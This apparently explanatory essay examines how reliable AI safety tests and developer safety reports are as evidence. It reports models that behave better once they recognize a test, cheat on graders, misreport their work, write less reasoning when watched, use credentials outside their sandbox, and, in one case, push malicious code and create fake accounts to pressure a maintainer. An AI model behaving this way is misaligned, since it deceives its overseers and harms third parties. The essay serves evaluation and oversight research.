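Suppose 98 percent of safe models pass a behavior test, and so do 30 percent of unsafe ones, because their bad behavior does not show up during the test. A safe model is then about 3.3 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one. Someone who was 80 percent sure that a model was safe should be 93 percent sure after it passes.

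Now suppose that unsafe models can recognize tests. Let q be the share that would pass anyway, r the chance that an unsafe model recognizes the test, and a the chance that recognition makes a model behave well when it would otherwise have failed. Then

share of unsafe models that pass = q + (1 − q) × r × a

| Recognizes the test (r) | Behaves well because of it (a) | Unsafe models that pass | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a model that passed is safe |
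|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 0% | 30% | 3.3 | 93% |
| 30% | 100% | 51% | 1.9 | 88% |
| 96% | 50% | 64% | 1.5 | 86% |
| 96% | 100% | 97% | 1.0 | 80% |

In the first row, models nearly always recognize the test, but this doesn't change what they do, so a pass is as informative as it would be if they didn't recognize it. In the last row, a pass is uninformative. The two rows differ only in a, so evidence about r alone isn't enough to judge how informative a pass is.

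Running more tests of the same kind may not help much. Suppose safe models always pass, half of the unsafe models recognize every test and behave, and the other half pass 30 percent of tests by luck. One pass then gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 in favor of safety. A hundred passes raise it only to 2, because the models that rely on luck would almost certainly fail at least one test, but those that recognize the tests would still pass them all.

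Failed tests remain more informative than passed ones. In the third row, 36 percent of unsafe models still fail, compared with 2 percent of safe ones, so a failure lowers the chance that the model is safe from 80 percent to about 18 percent.

### How often models recognize a test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines leading AI models before release, including Claude Mythos 5.2 from the US company Anthropic. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend.

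The 96 percent figure is high, but a model that considers whether it is being tested may not be sure that it is. A model that wondered about tests just as often during ordinary work could not tell the two apart, and would have to behave the same way in both. The figure would therefore be more informative alongside the same measurement for real use.

Other models have also shown signs of recognizing a test. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the AISI findings, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model produces before it answers.

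Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and acknowledged that this makes the model's real-world behavior harder to predict, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Three months earlier, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had listed as a limitation that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be undergoing a test.

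### Whether recognizing a test changes what a model does

The most direct way to measure whether a model behaves differently under testing is to tell it that it's being tested. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. The task was a honeypot, a trap that offers an obvious way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57 percent of runs without the sentence and 53 percent with it.

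In the formula, a was about 0.8 for the new model and 0.07 for the old one. But this was a couple of days' work with a single trap, and the author calls it very tentative. The added sentence could also have worked as a reminder to behave, which isn't the same as a model working out for itself that it's in a test. On the other hand, Fable 5.2 may already have suspected a trap in some runs without the sentence, in which case the true effect is larger.

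The same post describes a score that improved more than the behavior did. Across the author's whole benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time, and the next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5, about 30 percent. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with flaws that a model could exploit. The author's impression is that it lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and that the big improvement was limited to a narrower kind of opportunity. If so, someone who saw only the benchmark would overestimate how much more honest Fable 5.2 is.

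Anthropic has tried to measure how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator reviews transcripts of the company's behavioral audit using interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readouts connect the model's sense of being tested to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

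This figure is closer to r × a than to r, but it doesn't equal either. If a model decides to mention that the scenario looks artificial, the test has affected its choice, but nobody would call that misconduct. The 43 percent figure doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse than it would have otherwise, or by how much. This is cheema's main complaint about the system card, the technical report that Anthropic publishes with each model. The 43 and 96 percent figures also come from different tests, so dividing one by the other wouldn't estimate a.

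Test awareness may even make behavior worse. In July 2026 AISI gave an earlier model, Mythos 5, a hacking exercise that involved retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards used on Anthropic's public models were off. In 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

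Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid arguments, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. But it also often attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so its belief in a simulation may have been more an excuse than a cause. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend that testers count bad behavior as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

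Newer models have since done better in Anthropic's test of how often models use credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what they can reach. Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent, Pogorelec reports. Better training could produce this drop, but so could better recognition of tests. Anthropic and AISI disagreed about which explained newer models' better behavior even before Mythos 5.2 came out, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

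### Why a weak test is still worth running

Passing a test is still evidence of safety when models can tell they are being tested, as long as unsafe models fail more often than safe ones, which keeps the likelihood ratio above 1. In the third row of the table, models recognize nearly every test and half of the would-be failures turn into passes, yet a pass still raises confidence from 80 to 86 percent. Nobody has shown that any current model is in the last row. Testers also keep catching models behaving badly, which they couldn't do if every unsafe model recognized every test and behaved well because of it.

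The reply doesn't settle how large the ratio is. Someone who doesn't know how far it has fallen will trust a pass as much as before, and be 93 percent sure when she should be 86 percent sure. The test is then misleading as well as weak, like a human-made mark that more cheats have acquired than readers realize.

Testers can raise the ratio by making tests harder to recognize. AISI built a tool, based on Anthropic's open-source test framework Petri, that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Models considered that they might be in a test substantially less often with this tool than with Petri. Spence's theory explains why this helps. An unsafe model can easily behave well for an hour if it knows which hour counts. If it can't tell, it has to behave well all the time, and then it is no longer unsafe in the sense that matters to the public.

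Researchers can also estimate *a* directly if they can find a model's internal representation of "this is a test", suppress it, and compare the model's behavior with and without it. Anthropic's system card for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, has sections on measuring test awareness that the model doesn't voice and on inhibiting it internally. Outsiders can't easily repeat such work because they need access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. The method also depends on having found the right representation.

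People can also watch what models do in use. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into audits before release, monitoring during use and investigation after incidents. Monitoring catches behavior that tests miss because models are used far more than they are tested. If a model does something harmful once in a million conversations, 10,000 test conversations have about a 1 percent chance of showing it, while 100 million real ones would contain about a hundred cases. But some of the harm has happened by then, and somebody still has to notice it.

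AISI is worried that bad behavior by AI models will become harder to notice. A common way to detect it is to have one model review the actions and written reasoning of another. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than expected. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI found its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they were told that a monitor was reading it, so monitoring, like testing, can change the behavior it is meant to check. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

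### What a model says about itself

A model's statements about itself are mostly weak evidence, since a language model can produce a false sentence as easily as a true one. They can still be informative, depending on whether they make the model look more or less trustworthy.

The simplest such signal is an AI model admitting that it is an AI. People can believe a chat partner who says "I am an AI" because hardly any human would claim it falsely, and the same is true of an AI label on a picture. The claim "I am human" is less reliable. Suppose half of the partners on a chat service are AI systems, and 70 percent of those admit it when asked. Among every 100 partners, 50 humans and 15 AI systems will claim to be human, so the claim is true about 77 percent of the time. If only 20 percent of the AI systems admit it, the claim is true about 56 percent of the time, which is little better than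 the 50 percent the customer could assume without asking.

Testers can easily measure how often a model answers honestly when asked whether it is an AI, because they know which partners are machines. In June 2026, AISI released a benchmark for this called RealityTest, based on how real users probe whether they are talking to an AI, in five languages and in both text and speech. But a benchmark result applies only to the system tested, and a company that builds a chatbot on the same model may give it a human name and instruct it to stay in character.

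A model's account of its own work is hard to check. In one test, AISI compared models' reports to users with their private reasoning. It started each model partway through a task in which the earlier reasoning already involved sabotage, and looked at the cases where the model continued the sabotage. Mythos Preview's account differed from its reasoning in 65 percent of these cases, compared with 5 to 8 percent for two older models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI doesn't know why, and names evaluation awareness as an important limitation of the work. The researchers also set up the sabotage themselves, so the 65 percent isn't the rate at which the model deceives ordinary users.

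peralice ran into a smaller case by accident. Fable 5.2 seemed so honest in its reports that the author first assumed the grading software had a bug. In fact the model had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference mattered. Anyone who read the code could see this. Many of the people who use such a model to write programs can't read code, and they have only the model's description.

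A model's predictions about its own conduct deserve the most caution. Mythos 5 could correctly state that an attack would harm real people and then attack in the same kind of situation. Whatever produced its answers to moral questions didn't reliably control its actions, so interviewing a model can't replace observing what it does.

### Safety reports that developers write about their own models

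Most people will never test a model. They will hear that its developer tested it, and perhaps that it did well. In one system card, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its "most aligned model to date" on its automated behavioral audit, with better scores than three other Claude models. Anthropic designed the audit, ran it and reported the result itself, whereas the factories in Gujarat had to hire outside auditors.

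The reports do contain admissions that a company interested only in sales would leave out, and these are more believable than boasts. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

Outsiders can check parts of these reports. Anthropic gave METR, a research organization that measures what AI models can do, access to Mythos 5.1, and METR's findings were consistent with the company's assessment of how much the model could speed up AI research. That is independent evidence about one claim in a long document. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, reviews that card and compares it with earlier Anthropic cards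 and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It judges how transparent and verifiable the documents are but doesn't test the models.

Outside readers cannot detect some errors. Three days after Anthropic published a risk assessment of Mythos Preview in April 2026, it clarified that its adversarial testing had covered one key component of the monitoring system and not the whole system, according to the changelog in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). The first version would have given readers the wrong idea, and they could not have discovered the error without knowing what the testers had done. Anthropic deserves some credit for correcting it.

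The developer also decides what its results mean. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the newest card, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is still low. But he objects to Anthropic's decision that the model hadn't crossed a separate threshold for automating AI research, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up such work inside the company by a factor of about 1.9. He thinks most of these decisions turn out well but ultimately come down to "vibes", since nobody has specified in advance which numbers would cross the line. Organic inspectors, by contrast, apply a written standard that a farmer can cite to dispute a decision.

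Incidents show what a model did rather than what its developer expected, so they are a useful check on the reports, but only if somebody finds them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts in July and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to others. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. In August, while preparing material to share with METR, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed a batch of transcripts, and then found a fourth incident from January.

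So the prospect of an outside reader improved the company's own search. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no further cases as serious as the four. This is a much better basis for reassurance than the first search, although one Claude model was judging others and would have missed any blind spot they share.

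The Mythos 5 incident in AISI's tests is even stronger evidence. AISI ran the test, found the problem and published it on August 4, so Anthropic had no say in whether the public heard of it. In October the two organizations published separate investigations on the same day. Readers could compare the two accounts, a chance that buyers of Constant's grain and visitors to TRUSTe's sites never had.

### Which model is answering

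All of this evidence concerns a particular model, but a customer who pays to use that model over the internet can't see which model produced the text they get back. The model's identity is therefore a credence attribute. Because a smaller model, or a compressed copy of the right one, costs less to run, the provider has the same temptation as a farmer who could sell conventional carrots at the organic price.

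When a model's weights are public, outsiders can check whether a commercial service is really running it. In 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin sent the same prompts many times to commercial services and to a reference copy of the model, then tested whether the two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same source. A single answer isn't enough to tell, because a language model's output varies from run to run, but the pattern over many answers is hard to mistake. Of the 31 services they tested that offered Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers with a different pattern from Meta's published version. If the test wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest services, it would have flagged only one or two of the 31 by chance.

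A mismatch isn't proof of fraud, since the provider may have compressed the model to make it faster, used different settings or made a mistake. Some compressed copies work nearly as well as the original. But the results of a safety test on the original may not hold for an altered version, and the customer didn't know the model had been altered.

Will Cai and colleagues found in 2025 that audits based only on a service's text have trouble detecting subtle changes to the model. Comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to each word works better, but many services don't reveal them. The researchers suggest secure hardware that can prove which program it ran. As with Nikon's camera, the reliability of that proof would depend on how well the hardware protects its key.

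Closed models like Claude or Gemini have no public reference copy, so outsiders can't run the comparison unless the developer supplies one. Customers can repeat the same questions over several months and see whether the answers change, but they can't tell whether the model they started with was the one described in the safety report.

Providers also swap models openly. Pogorelec reports that when Fable 5.2 blocks a cybersecurity request, Anthropic answers it with the older Opus 4.8, and that it answers blocked biology requests with Opus 5. Anthropic announced this and does it for safety reasons. Still, someone who wanted to know how the system handles a sensitive biology question would have to read the safety report for Opus 5, even though the product is called Fable.
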